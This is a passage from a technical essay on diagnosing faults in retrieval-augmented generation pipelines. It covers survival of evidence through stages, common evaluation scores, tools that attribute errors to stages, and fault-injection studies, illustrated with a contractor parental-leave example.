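| Packing into the token budget | 0.95 | 693 |

Multiplying the shares of evidence kept at each stage gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.69. No stage loses more than a tenth of the evidence it receives, but about 31% of the evidence never reaches the generator. The rewriter shares a row with the retriever because it outputs a query, which contains no evidence. A developer can separate their effects by searching again with the original question and comparing the results.

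The formula works even if losses at different stages are related, as long as each rate is measured on the text that the earlier stages supply. A reranker tested on another retriever's results may have a different rate, and multiplying by that rate could give the wrong total.

The product also applies to only one piece of evidence, while many questions need several. If a question needs two pieces and each has a 0.69 chance of arriving, both arrive with probability 0.48 if the losses are independent, or between 0.39 and 0.69 depending on how often the losses coincide. An average can also hide which pieces are at risk. The handbook's main rule resembles most questions about leave and will usually survive, but the exception may not. Agents that search repeatedly need a different count, because a later search can find evidence that an earlier one missed.

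### What the common scores measure

Most RAG evaluations don't follow evidence through the stages. They use a few scores that compare the question, the context, the answer and sometimes a reference answer. The best-known set comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, who designed their scores for systems without reference answers. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into a set of statements *S* and picks out the subset *V* that the context supports. To measure answer relevance, the model writes *n* questions that the answer would fit, and a program compares their embeddings with that of the real question:

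$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{|V|}{|S|},\qquad \text{answer relevance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(g(q),g(q_i)\big).$$

Their third score, context relevance, is the share of the context's sentences that a model selects as useful for answering the question.

Two further scores usually need a reference answer. Context recall, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it, is the share of the reference answer's claims that the context supports. Context precision rewards a list for placing relevant chunks near the top. According to Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page of the tool's current documentation, the formula is

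$$\text{context precision@}K=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{precision@}k\cdot v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k},$$

where *vₖ* is 1 if the chunk at rank *k* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and precision@*k* is the share of the first *k* chunks that are relevant.

Other sources use the same name for different formulas. If a list has two chunks and only the second is relevant, Ragas scores it 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* scores it 0.25 because it divides by *K* (here 2) instead of the number of relevant chunks. If the relevant chunk comes first, the scores are 1 and 0.5 respectively. Developers should check the formula before comparing two systems' published scores.

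*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed set of scores. A language model splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims, then checks the claims against each other and against the retrieved chunks. This gives a recall score like the one above and a simpler context precision, the share of chunks that support at least one reference claim. It also gives context utilisation, the share of retrieved reference claims that appear in the answer.

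ARES, also from 2023, scores the same three qualities as the original Ragas but predicts the scores differently. Ru and colleagues compared the frameworks' scores with human preferences on 280 pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.62 for RAGChecker, 0.48 for the best Ragas score and 0.18 for the best ARES score, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators. The best ARES score was answer relevance, which ignores the reference answer that RAGChecker uses, so the low correlation doesn't show that ARES is a poor tool.

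| Score | What it compares | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Answer and reference answer | Any fault behind a correct answer, and the source of a wrong one |
| Faithfulness | Answer and context | Any fault before the generator |
| Answer relevance | Answer and question | Any fault that leaves the answer on topic |
| Context precision | Each chunk and the reference answer | Evidence that is missing from the list |
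| Context recall | Reference answer and context | The stage that lost the evidence, and any mistake by the generator |

*ragR* (2026) presents a software package that computes four of these scores, and argues that together they help distinguish retrieval failures from generation failures. That is fair for a system with only a retriever and a generator, but in a longer pipeline, low context recall could come from the rewriter, retriever, reranker or compressor. The score also depends on which text the developer enters as the context. If the developer enters the retriever's output, perfect recall doesn't rule out a loss of evidence at a later stage. Computing recall after every stage would show where evidence was lost, and the results would form the survival chain above.

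### Why a faithful answer can be wrong

In the earlier case, the compressor reduced both handbook passages to the main rule. If the chatbot then answers "You get sixteen weeks of parental leave," the answer is wrong but would pass on all three of the original Ragas scores. Faithfulness is 1/1 because the context supports the answer's only statement. Answer relevance is high because a model given that answer would write a question much like the contractor's. Context relevance is also 1/1 because the only sentence in the context is about the length of leave.

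Only a comparison with the reference answer, "Contractors get no parental leave", exposes the mistake. Accuracy is 0. Context recall is also 0 because the context doesn't support the reference answer's one claim.

Faithfulness depends on the answer *a* and the final text *P*, but not on the documents *D*, so if a stage changes *P* and the generator follows the changed text, the score stays at 1. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. Comparing the answer with the full documents is better, but only if the checker also looks for text that limits or contradicts the answer, because the main rule by itself still appears to support "sixteen weeks".

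A more accurate judge won't remove this limit. Es and colleagues found that their faithfulness score matched human annotators' choices in 95% of comparisons on 50 questions about recent events. Each comparison paired an answer written from a Wikipedia extract with one written without it, so the context was sound by design.

Ru and colleagues measured the gap between faithfulness and correctness in eight pipelines, built from two retrievers and four generators. On 4,162 questions, retrieved chunks supported 88% to 96% of the claims in the answers, but the reference answers supported only 52% to 62%. By this standard, 38% of claims were wrong in the best pipeline. The paper's breakdown of wrong claims implies that retrieved text supported about 85% of them in that pipeline, and 78% to 92% across all eight. Most of the wrong claims came from chunks that also contained correct information, which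 suggests that the generators tended to rely on a relevant chunk as a whole.

These figures overstate the number of false claims, because a true detail that the reference answer doesn't mention counts as wrong. The generators also date from 2024 or earlier. Even so, a generator could score high on faithfulness and still make many claims that the reference answers didn't support.

### Why a correct answer can hide a failed search

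If someone asks "Do contractors get parental leave?", a model may correctly answer "No" because that is common practice, even though the pipeline lost the exception that excludes contractors. Measuring only the accuracy of the answer would miss this fault.

For questions that need one piece of evidence, let *r* be the share for which the evidence arrives. Let *c*₁ be the generator's accuracy when it has the evidence and *c*₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

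$$\text{accuracy}=r\,c_1+(1-r)\,c_0.$$

With *r* = 0.69, *c*₁ = 0.90 and *c*₀ = 0.30, accuracy is 0.621 + 0.093, or about 71%. About 13% of the correct answers come from runs that lost the evidence. A generator with more general knowledge might raise *c*₀ to 0.50, which would raise accuracy to 78% with no improvement in retrieval. On questions about a private handbook, *c*₀ might be only 0.05, and the same pipeline would score 64%.

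RAGChecker's self-knowledge score covers part of this problem. It measures the share of an answer's claims that are correct but unsupported by any retrieved chunk. The score ranged from 0.8% to 3.4% across the eight pipelines and fell for every generator when the better retriever replaced keyword search. A simpler remedy is to report accuracy separately according to whether the evidence for a question reached the generator.

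### Assigning a wrong answer to a stage

Two recent tools try to name the stage behind each wrong answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, present one called RAGEC. They tested it on a pipeline with a chunker, retriever, reranker and generator. Where the test set doesn't mark the evidence chunks, GPT-4o-mini looks for them ten times, and RAGEC keeps those it picks more than eight times. RAGEC then works backwards and stops at the first rule that applies:

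1. If there are no evidence chunks, the error belongs to generation, since the question probably has no answer in the documents.
2. If more than half of the evidence chunks reached the generator, it belongs to generation.
3. If the reranker removed any evidence chunk that the retriever had found, it belongs to reranking.
4. If the evidence chunks contain fewer than 80% of the question's key concepts, it belongs to chunking.
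5. Otherwise, it belongs to retrieval.

RAGExplorer, a tool for comparing pipelines (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026), works forwards through the pipeline. It first sets aside answers to unanswerable questions and answers in the wrong format. If fewer than 70% of the evidence sentences appear in the list available for reranking, the label is "missed the top ranked documents". If the list reaches 70% but the final context does not, the label is "not in context". If the final context has all the evidence, the label is "not extracted", meaning the generator failed to use it. For the remaining cases, a language model decides whether the answer was incomplete or at the wrong level of detail.

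Tian and colleagues chose 70% because systems often answered correctly with only part of the marked evidence. But the threshold's effect depends on how many pieces of evidence a question has. A question with two or three pieces needs all of them, because losing one leaves 50% or 67%. With four, a pipeline can lose the decisive exception and still pass with 75%. The next table applies both sets of rules to invented runs that ended in a wrong answer.

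| What happened | RAGEC's label | RAGExplorer's label |
|---|---|---|
| The reranker removed one of three needed chunks | Generation | Not in context |
| The reranker removed one of four needed chunks | Generation | A generation failure |
| Three chunks state the same fact, one arrived, and the generator misread it | Reranking | Not in context |
| The rewriter dropped "contractor", so the search found one of two needed chunks | Retrieval | Missed the top ranked documents |
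| Both needed chunks survived the cut-off, but the compressor deleted the exception | Generation | Not extracted |

(The last row assumes that the tools check the chunks before compression.)

Neither tool gives the right cause in most of these runs. Partial evidence makes the generator look responsible for a reranker's mistake, and duplicated evidence makes the reranker look responsible for the generator's. Leung and colleagues acknowledge the problem with duplicates but argue that a reranker is unlikely to treat two chunks with the same answer differently. That may hold for their data, but a cut-off can fall between two chunks with almost equal scores. Evidence spread over several chunks is also hard to count because the chunks aren't equally important. One of three copies of a fact is enough to answer a question, while two of three linked facts may not be. A better rule would group the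 chunks by the fact they establish and require at least one chunk from each group.

RAGEC matched the human annotators' choice of stage for 57.8% of 377 wrong answers. This was better than asking GPT-4o-mini to choose the error type in one step (41.1%) or to examine the stages in order (47.5%). But Leung and colleagues chose the design that agreed best with these annotations, so it may do worse on new data. Of the 122 errors that RAGEC assigned to generation, the annotators traced 60 to an earlier stage. Part of the disagreement arises because the annotators looked for the earliest faulty stage, while RAGEC starts with the last.

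The labels can still be useful in aggregate. They indicated broken context between chunks and missing evidence, so Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed on more chunks. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, although generation errors rose from 272 to 288. They did not compare these results with those of a developer who made the same common changes without a diagnosis.

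If each run is labelled only by the first rule it matches, other faults go unrecorded. For example, when the retriever misses one needed chunk and the reranker removes another, the label doesn't show the reranker's error. In one case study with RAGExplorer, an expert changed the overlap between neighbouring chunks from 200 to 0. Average accuracy hardly changed, but fewer errors were labelled "missed the top ranked documents" and more were labelled "not in context". The search was finding more evidence, but the cut-off then removed it. The expert then added a reranker.

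In another case, a pipeline with a large embedder and a large reranker answered 55% of questions correctly, while one with small versions of both answered 59%. The larger pair made more errors at the cut-off and in generation. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the large embedder, which retrieved similar but distracting chunks. If so, the reranker's survival rate depended on the retriever before it. Both tools examine only wrong answers, so they can't find faults hidden behind correct ones.

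### When recovering the evidence isn't enough

The accuracy formula suggests that finding more evidence should produce more correct answers, as long as *c*₁ is well above *c*₀. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain than it suggests on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions each need two to four linked facts.

One study compared a search agent, A-RAG, with ExecutionRAG, a version that keeps a list of unanswered sub-questions. Both used the same generator (GPT-4o-mini), documents and search tools, so if the list helps the agent retrieve a missing passage, the retriever must have been able to find it all along, given the right query. One question was who married the publisher of *The North Star*. A-RAG searched for the wife of William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper. ExecutionRAG had recorded the publisher, Frederick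 Douglass, on its list and found the correct answer, Helen Pitts Douglass.

The table shows the number of wrong answers with each of two embedding models.

| Cause assigned | MiniLM: A-RAG | MiniLM: ExecutionRAG | Qwen3: A-RAG | Qwen3: ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Scoring disagreement | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
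| **Total** | **551** | **533** | **577** | **572** |

Errors from missing evidence fell by 148 and 109, but total errors fell by only 18 and 5. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty shifted from finding evidence to checking whether it was sufficient.

The shift partly reflects how errors were labelled. When ExecutionRAG marked a sub-question as answered too early, the mistake counted as a reasoning error even if evidence was still missing. A-RAG keeps no list of sub-questions, so a similar mistake usually counted as missing evidence. Cases where an agent gave up because it lacked a passage also went into a separate category. The fall in missing-evidence errors therefore overstates how many wrong answers were given with all the necessary evidence.

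The totals are also uncertain. For ExecutionRAG with MiniLM, the main accuracy result of 50.2% implies 498 wrong answers, not 533. The reduction would then be 53 instead of 18, still far below 148. Recovered evidence may also help less than average because these questions are harder, which lowers *c*₁ for them. A stronger generator might benefit more.

### Replacing one stage's output

To test whether a stage caused a wrong answer, a developer can replace its output with an ideal one and run the rest of the pipeline again. An ideal rewriter keeps every condition in the question, and an ideal reranker moves all the evidence it receives to the top. The ideal output must be based on the input the stage actually received, or the test would also correct errors made by earlier stages.

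Suppose the rewriter drops "contractor", and the reranker would place the exception below the cut-off even if the search had found it.

| Stage replaced | Exception retrieved | Exception passed on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Sixteen weeks |
| Rewriter | Yes | No | Sixteen weeks |
| Reranker | No | No | Sixteen weeks |
| Both | Yes | Yes | None |

Replacing either stage alone changes nothing, so a developer who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither is at fault. Testing stages in pairs avoids this mistake but takes more runs.

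Replacement across a whole test set also shows how much repairing a stage could improve results. In the earlier example, an ideal reranker would raise evidence survival from 0.69 to 0.77. With *c*₁ = 0.90 and *c*₀ = 0.30, accuracy would rise by 0.077 × 0.60, or about five percentage points, if the rates for later stages stayed the same.

RAGExplorer offers a simpler version for single questions. A user can remove a chunk from the context or swap it for one from another pipeline, then generate the answer again. If removing a suspected distraction turns a wrong answer into a right one, that is evidence the chunk caused the error. But a generator can give different answers to the same input, so the user should run it several times with each context. Adding the missing evidence to the existing context is a fairer test than writing a short, perfect context, which would also remove distractions.

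### Rewording the question

A pipeline should give the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. Suppose three users who are contractors and started in 2025 ask:

- "How many weeks of parental leave do I get as a contractor who started in 2025?" The answer is "None".
- "I joined as a contractor in 2025. How long is my parental leave?" The answer is "Sixteen weeks".
- "What parental leave do contractors with a 2025 start date receive?" The answer is "None".

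One simple measure of stability is the share of pairs with matching answers, here one out of three. The stages' outputs can then show where the runs diverged. Suppose the final context contained the main rule, the application deadline and the exception for the first wording, but the main rule, the deadline and the pension rule for the second. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared chunks by the number of different chunks in the two sets:

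$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5.$$

If the retriever had returned the same chunks for both wordings, the difference must have arisen in the reranker or at the cut-off.

Some rewordings in the experiment by Jang and colleagues changed the meaning, so someone has to confirm that rewordings preserve it. Running the original wording several times gives a baseline for random variation.

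A pipeline that always loses the exception would tell all three users "sixteen weeks" and get a perfect stability score, even if the answer is wrong. The test therefore also needs some changes that should alter the answer. If "contractor" becomes "permanent employee", the correct answer changes from none to sixteen weeks, and a pipeline that gives both users the same answer has lost the condition somewhere.

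## Injecting faults to see how they spread

Replacing a faulty output with an ideal one shows whether the repair corrects the answer. In fault injection, an experimenter does the reverse, taking a question that the pipeline can answer, damaging the input or output of one stage during a new run, and recording what the later stages do.

### Why a finished trace isn't enough

A trace is the record of what each stage received and returned. Suppose the trace of a wrong answer contains an odd rewritten query followed by weak search results. The rewrite may have caused the weak results, or the documents may contain too little about the subject for any query to have done well. Difficult questions tend to produce odd rewrites, weak results and wrong answers together, whether or not one causes another.

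Injection removes this doubt because the experimenter decides which runs contain the fault. In the notation of causal analysis, "do" marks a condition that the experimenter sets, and the effect of a fault *f* is

$$\text{effect}(f)=P(\text{wrong}\mid do(f))-P(\text{wrong}\mid do(\text{no change})).$$

Reading traces gives only *P*(wrong | *f*), the share of wrong answers among runs in which the fault happened to occur. Subtracting the second term removes the runs that would have failed without the fault.

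The change also has to happen while the pipeline is running. Editing the query in a stored trace leaves the search results from the old query in place. In a live run, the retriever searches with the damaged query, and an agent may respond to the poor results with another search.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) examines whether a trace lets a reader distinguish the origin of a failure from its first visible deviation and later symptoms. If the rewriter drops "contractor", the origin is the rewritten query, but the first visible deviation may be a list of results without the exception. An experimenter who injects a fault already knows the origin.

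### The RAGLog Faults dataset

Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog Faults, the largest set of such runs for ordinary RAG pipelines, to train and test a fault detector. It has 3,134 runs of five open-source pipelines: RAGFlow, LightRAG, Quivr, Onyx and Verba. All five embed the question, retrieve chunks and generate an answer. Quivr and Onyx also rewrite the question, and RAGFlow, LightRAG and Quivr rerank the results. Where the designs allowed it, each pipeline used chunks of about 512 tokens and passed six of them to the generator.

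The questions come from three public sets. DragonBall contains generated documents on finance, law and medicine. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO pairs Bing searches with web passages. The main test ran 100 questions from each set through every pipeline, giving 1,500 natural runs, in which nothing was deliberately changed.

For the injected runs, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) sat between each pipeline and the outside services it called. The proxy identified the stage each call came from, changed the request or the response, and sent it on in the format the pipeline expected. The pipeline's code stayed the same, and every later stage worked with the damaged text.

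Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged each stage of each run. They saw the reference answer, the marked evidence and the full trace, but were not told whether or where a fault had been injected. They recorded their findings using the fault types of Leung and colleagues, with two additions for the rewriter and embedder. Fixed rules then turned the findings into labels. When the two judges disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 decided.

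The rule for retrievers is lenient. A retriever counts as faulty only if none of its chunks contains information needed for the answer, so a retriever that found the main parental leave policy but missed the exception would pass. A reranker that removed the exception would count as faulty, because its rule covers any needed information that was available but didn't reach the generator.

The judges agreed on 94% of stage decisions. Most stages work, so two judges who rarely reported faults would often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.72 overall but only 0.47 for the rewriter. No person checked the labels of the test runs.

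### Faults in ordinary runs

| Stage | Runs with the stage | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 600 | 42 | 7.0% |
| Embedder | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% |
| Retriever | 1,500 | 227 | 15.1% |
| Reranker | 900 | 62 | 6.9% |
| Generator | 1,500 | 329 | 21.9% |

Of the 1,500 natural runs, 551 (37%) had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those still ended in a correct answer. A developer who scored only the answers would have counted all 202 as successes.

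In most of the 202 runs with these hidden faults, the only fault was the generator's own, such as an unsupported detail in an otherwise correct answer, rather than a failure to find or pass on evidence. The four stages before the generator had 341 faults between them, and at least 252 of those were in runs with wrong answers. That leaves at most 89 faults, so at most 89 of the 202 runs had a fault before the generator and at least 113 had only a generator fault.

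Some of those details may have been harmless. In a separate set of development runs, Naveed and colleagues reviewed 64 correct answers that the judges had faulted only for unsupported statements, and changed 19 of the labels. They did not change the test labels, so 202 is probably somewhat too high.

Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator. The labels support the statement in Naveed and colleagues' introduction that these runs "have at least one faulty stage before the generator", but not their later claim that an earlier stage caused the wrong answers. The association is strong, since at least 74% of runs with an earlier fault gave a wrong answer, compared with about 9% of the rest. But a question on which the retriever fails may also be one that the generator would have got wrong even with the right passage.

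### What the injected faults did

The injected runs give stronger evidence of cause than the natural runs, because they used only questions that the same pipeline had already handled without a fault. Runs without a fault rarely give a wrong answer. Only 8 of the 949 natural runs without a labelled fault did.

The next table covers the final test set of 480 injected runs. A fault is "confirmed" if the judges found one at the stage where the injector made its change. The last two columns count only confirmed faults.

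| Stage | Change | Injected | Confirmed | Later stage also faulty | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Add a wrong year, swap the entity, or drop a date or qualifier | 60 | 60 | 25 | 17 (28%) |
| Embedder | Cut the query in half or misspell its main name | 150 | 150 | 21 | 19 (13%) |
| Retriever | Remove the evidence chunks | 60 | 50 | 8 | 49 (98%) |
| Reranker | Move evidence below the cut-off | 60 | 29 | 8 | 26 (90%) |
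| Generator | Surround the evidence with passages about similar subjects | 150 | 33 | – | 17 (52%) |

The pipeline nearly always answered wrongly when it lost the evidence, but usually not when the query was damaged. However, "confirmed" means something different at each stage. A rewriter fault was confirmed if the query had changed, while a retriever fault was confirmed if the needed information was missing, which made a wrong answer close to inevitable. The rates therefore show only that a changed query often still finds the evidence, not that rewriters are safer than retrievers.

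How often a changed query leads to a wrong answer depends on the change. Swapping the entity led to a wrong answer in 10 of 16 runs, cutting the query in half in 16 of 76, adding a wrong year in 7 of 43, and misspelling a name in 3 of 74. The collections were small, with 108 documents for DragonBall and 200 for each of the others. A query with the wrong year has few competing documents to retrieve in a collection of that size, so the same error could cause more wrong answers in a larger collection, such as a company archive.

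The test set contains only one case of a dropped date or qualifier. The pipeline answered that question correctly, but one run is almost no evidence of how it handles rewrites that drop a qualifier, such as removing "contractor" from the handbook question.

In at least 41 of the 49 wrong answers that followed a retriever fault, the judges found no errors in any later stage. The generator had done what it should with the text it received, for example by saying that the information was missing.

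### Absorption and masking

The injector made its change in all 480 runs, but the judges confirmed no fault in 158 of them. When the injector moved all the marked evidence below the reranker's cut-off, the judges confirmed a fault in 20 of 30 runs. In the other 10, another chunk presumably supplied the same facts. When the injector moved only one of several evidence chunks, the judges confirmed a fault in 9 of 30 runs. Generators handled the added distractions without a confirmed fault in 117 of 150 runs.

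Absorption was more common across all the injections than the table suggests. Naveed and colleagues made 634 injections, and the judges confirmed 345 of them (54%). They then chose 480 runs, 30 for each combination of pipeline and stage, and gave priority to confirmed faults, which raised the confirmed share to 67%. This selection suits a test of a fault detector, which needs plenty of real faults, but it makes the table a poor guide to how often a random disturbance does harm. However, the study used only questions that had previously gone well, which may make absorption look more common than it is, because harder questions may have less spare evidence to absorb a fault.

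Masking is different because the fault remains but something else hides it. For example, a generator that answers correctly from its training can mask a retriever's failure to find the evidence.

A developer can tolerate an absorbed fault more easily than a masked one. If the handbook states the contractor exception in two places, losing one copy does no harm, because the remaining copy still gives the generator the exception, for this contractor and for others. When the only copy is lost, the generator may happen to guess "none" correctly, but the next person to ask may get "sixteen weeks".

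The most visible symptom of a fault can also point to the wrong stage. In one of Naveed and colleagues' examples, a chatbot replies that the documents don't mention how many days of leave new employees get. The developer suspects the retriever, but the logs show that the generator had the right passage and didn't use it.

Scoring only the output can't reveal a masked fault. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 50 runs of an agent that extracts values from datasheets. The experimenters withheld either the tools for navigating the document or those for cross-checking the result, then set the final value to a correct one. A check of the values flagged none of the runs. Two simple rules flagged all 50, but this was certain in advance because they looked for exactly the steps that the experimenters had prevented.

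A pipeline with enough redundancy to tolerate one fault may still fail when two occur together. In *VERSE* (2026), 35.7% of the 3,868 single faults injected into successful agent runs made the run fail. When the experimenters injected certain faults in pairs, 81.0% of runs failed, a higher rate than with either fault alone. Naveed and colleagues injected one fault at a time, although some of their natural runs contained several faults, so their results may understate the harm when two stages go wrong together.

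### Faults at a known search

An agent that searches several times has more chances to recover from a fault, but there are also more places where a fault can go unnoticed. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested this with a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP. It treats each search, with its sub-query and results, as one hop. The program damages a chosen hop, and the same agent then continues from the next one, writing new sub-queries and deciding when to answer.

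In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions from MuSiQue that need three linked facts. In runs that had originally ended in a correct answer, the program emptied the results of one hop, replaced them with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent still answered correctly in 484 of 584 damaged runs (83%). On HotpotQA, an easier question set, it recovered in 96% to 98% of runs, which left too few failures to study.

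Pothuru and colleagues then gave the 100 failed MuSiQue runs to several diagnostic methods and counted how often each one named the damaged hop:

- The coverage method checks how much of the correct final answer appears in each hop's results, and blames the first hop that falls below a threshold.
- The judge is a language model that reads the trace and picks the earliest hop that went wrong.
- Frozen-hop repair searches again for one hop at a time in the undamaged documents, leaves the other hops as they were, and asks the agent for an answer. It blames the first hop whose repair makes the answer correct.
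- Suffix regeneration also repairs one hop at a time, but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

All four use the reference answer, so a developer could not run them on live questions. Pothuru and colleagues used the first three and added a rule that always attributes the error to the first hop. The totals in the last column are sums of their counts.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 runs) | Hop 2 (36 runs) | Hop 3 (21 runs) | All 100 |
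|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 39 (91%) | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Judge | 11 (26%) | 9 (25%) | 9 (43%) | 29 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 22 (51%) | 9 (25%) | 10 (48%) | 41 |
| Always hop 1 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The second experiment changed a single fact in otherwise relevant results, a fault that is harder to spot in a trace. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each acted as the agent on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with the other model as the judge.

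| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 runs) | Hop 2 (51 runs) | Hop 3 (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Frozen-hop repair | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Suffix regeneration | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The two repair methods have no result for hop 3 because they could try only two repairs and always started with the earliest hop.

The agent repeated the altered fact in its answer in only 60 of 527 damaged runs, and gave some other wrong answer in 117. Pothuru and colleagues call a fault "absorbed" when the agent repeats the altered fact, which is almost the opposite of what Naveed and colleagues mean by the word. The agent still answered correctly in about 70% of runs with a fault at the first or second hop, but in only 27% with a fault at the third. The third-hop runs all came from the harder MuSiQue questions, which may explain part of the drop.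 The program altered only the agent's copy of the text, so a later search could still find the original. Recovering from a false statement in the document collection itself would be harder.

### Why blaming the first hop can look good

In the first experiment, 43 of the 100 failures began at hop 1, so a rule that always blames the first hop was right 43 times, more than any real method. If a prediction within one hop of the fault also counts as correct, the rule scores 79%, because it also gets credit for every fault at hop 2.

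The coverage method behaves almost like this rule. It attributed 96 of the 100 failures to hop 1 because it faults a hop for not retrieving the final answer, and the first search for a linked question usually returns an intermediate fact. For the question about the wife of the publisher of *The North Star*, the first search has to find Frederick Douglass. A good passage about him as a publisher need not name Helen Pitts Douglass, but the coverage method would still attribute the failure to that hop.

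This also makes the zeros at hops 2 and 3 weak evidence that faults are hard to trace once the agent has moved on, since the method would probably have picked hop 1 whether or not it had a fault. The low scores of the judge and frozen-hop repair are better evidence that later faults are hard to locate, though these scores are hard to compare between hops because each column contains different questions.

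Other benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, in each benchmark it examined, a predictor could match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps, by using surface cues that happened to correlate with the labels. Reporting accuracy separately for each hop, alongside the score from always guessing the same answer, would reveal such shortcuts.

### Re-running against reading

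Intervention is clearly the better way to label a fault for a test, but less clearly the better way to diagnose a failure. In the first experiment, frozen-hop repair found 41 of the 100 faults, while the judge, which only read the trace, found 29. Picking one of the three hops at random would find about 33. For an altered fact at hop 2, repair found 30 of 51 and the judge found 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repair also used about 1.7 times as many tokens per diagnosis.

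The methods can disagree about which hop caused a failure. One question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. The agent first found that he was born in Indonesia, then that the other country was East Timor, and finally that its president was Francisco Guterres. When the program changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second hop, the agent replied that the president's name was not available. The coverage method and suffix regeneration blamed hop 1, the judge blamed hop 3, and only frozen-hop repair blamed hop 2, where the program had made the change.

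Suffix regeneration probably fails here because it repairs too much. When it redoes everything after hop 1, it also replaces the damaged second hop, so the answer becomes correct and the method wrongly attributes the fault to hop 1. Frozen-hop repair can repair too little. If an early fault led the agent to search for the wrong thing later, fixing only the early hop leaves the bad later results in place.

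Many tools combine reading the trace with re-running the system. *DoVer* (2025) makes an edit for each suspected cause, repeats the run from that point and checks whether the outcome changes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) first proposes a faulty step from the trace, then re-runs the system from there. In this method, a successful check counts as evidence about that step but does not establish the full cause.

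This caution is sensible because a repair can work at a stage that didn't cause the error. Adding the contractor exception to the generator's context would correct the answer even if the rewriter had lost it. *DoVer* accepts that many failures have more than one workable repair, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that an effective intervention does not have to target the earliest cause. Any effective repair may satisfy a developer who wants the chatbot to work, but deciding which stage to monitor requires knowing where the error began.

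Traces can still narrow the search. *VERSE* used a supervising model to diagnose 1,354 runs with a known fault. The model's suggestions included the correct type of fault in 98.7% of runs, but it identified the exact step in only 36.9%.

AgenticRAG-FP also lacks the second term of the effect formula, because Pothuru and colleagues did not resume any runs without a fault. The models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so a few of the 100 failures may have had nothing to do with the damaged hop. No method could have diagnosed those correctly. Naveed and colleagues did not repeat any runs unmodified either, but only 5 of their 158 runs with unconfirmed injections (about 3%) ended in a wrong answer, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem.

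### Stages without an injection test

Neither study injected faults into a compressor, a compaction step or a memory store. The five pipelines passed whole chunks to the generator and kept no chat history between questions. AgenticRAG-FP damaged only searches within a single question. Its design allows for query drift, but the reported experiments don't include it. The 71% figure for faults before the generator therefore leaves out three of the decision points where the handbook's exception could disappear.

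*VERSE* comes closest to filling the gap. Faults in an agent's context turned only 6.7% of successful runs into failures, and cutting the context short did so in only 0.4%. These rates count only whether the whole run failed, so they don't show that losing context is safe. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, agents kept their scores even though their summaries lost the user's rules.

Some experiments on single components did intervene. In *Governance Decay*, Chen restored a lost rule to a summary, and the violations stopped. Xiong and colleagues replaced the wrong paths in a driving agent's memory with correct ones. Neither test included a retriever or reranker that could have stopped the fault from spreading or introduced another.

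Naveed and colleagues' method could work on a compressor with little change. The injector would delete the contractor exception from the shortened text and let the generator answer. A memory store is harder to test, because the fault enters in one conversation and takes effect in another. The experimenter would have to copy the store in March, remove the user's status from one copy, continue the same conversations with both, and compare the answers in June.

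## Detecting faults in live systems

An experimenter who deletes the contractor exception knows which stage caused the wrong answer, but in live use nobody knows that anything is missing. The contractor reads "sixteen weeks" and closes the chat, having no reason to doubt the answer.

Debugging usually starts from a known failure, such as a failing test, and works back to the cause. A live pipeline rarely offers a known failure to start from. Reference answers would help, but experts would have to write them for questions nobody has asked yet, and revise them whenever the documents changed. The evidence is also scattered. The five pipelines that Naveed and colleagues studied used models and services from seven providers, each with its own formats. Two searched their documents inside their own program, so the search made no outside call that a proxy could log.

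### What a trace contains

Tracing tools address the scattering. Many follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start time, end time and named fields.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, require the span for a model call to name the operation and the provider. They recommend adding token counts and settings such as temperature. Messages, search queries and retrieved documents are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if a developer turns them on. A recorded document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. For an embedding call, the conventions list the model, the number of dimensions and the token count, but no field for the text, so the span would not show a misspelled query.

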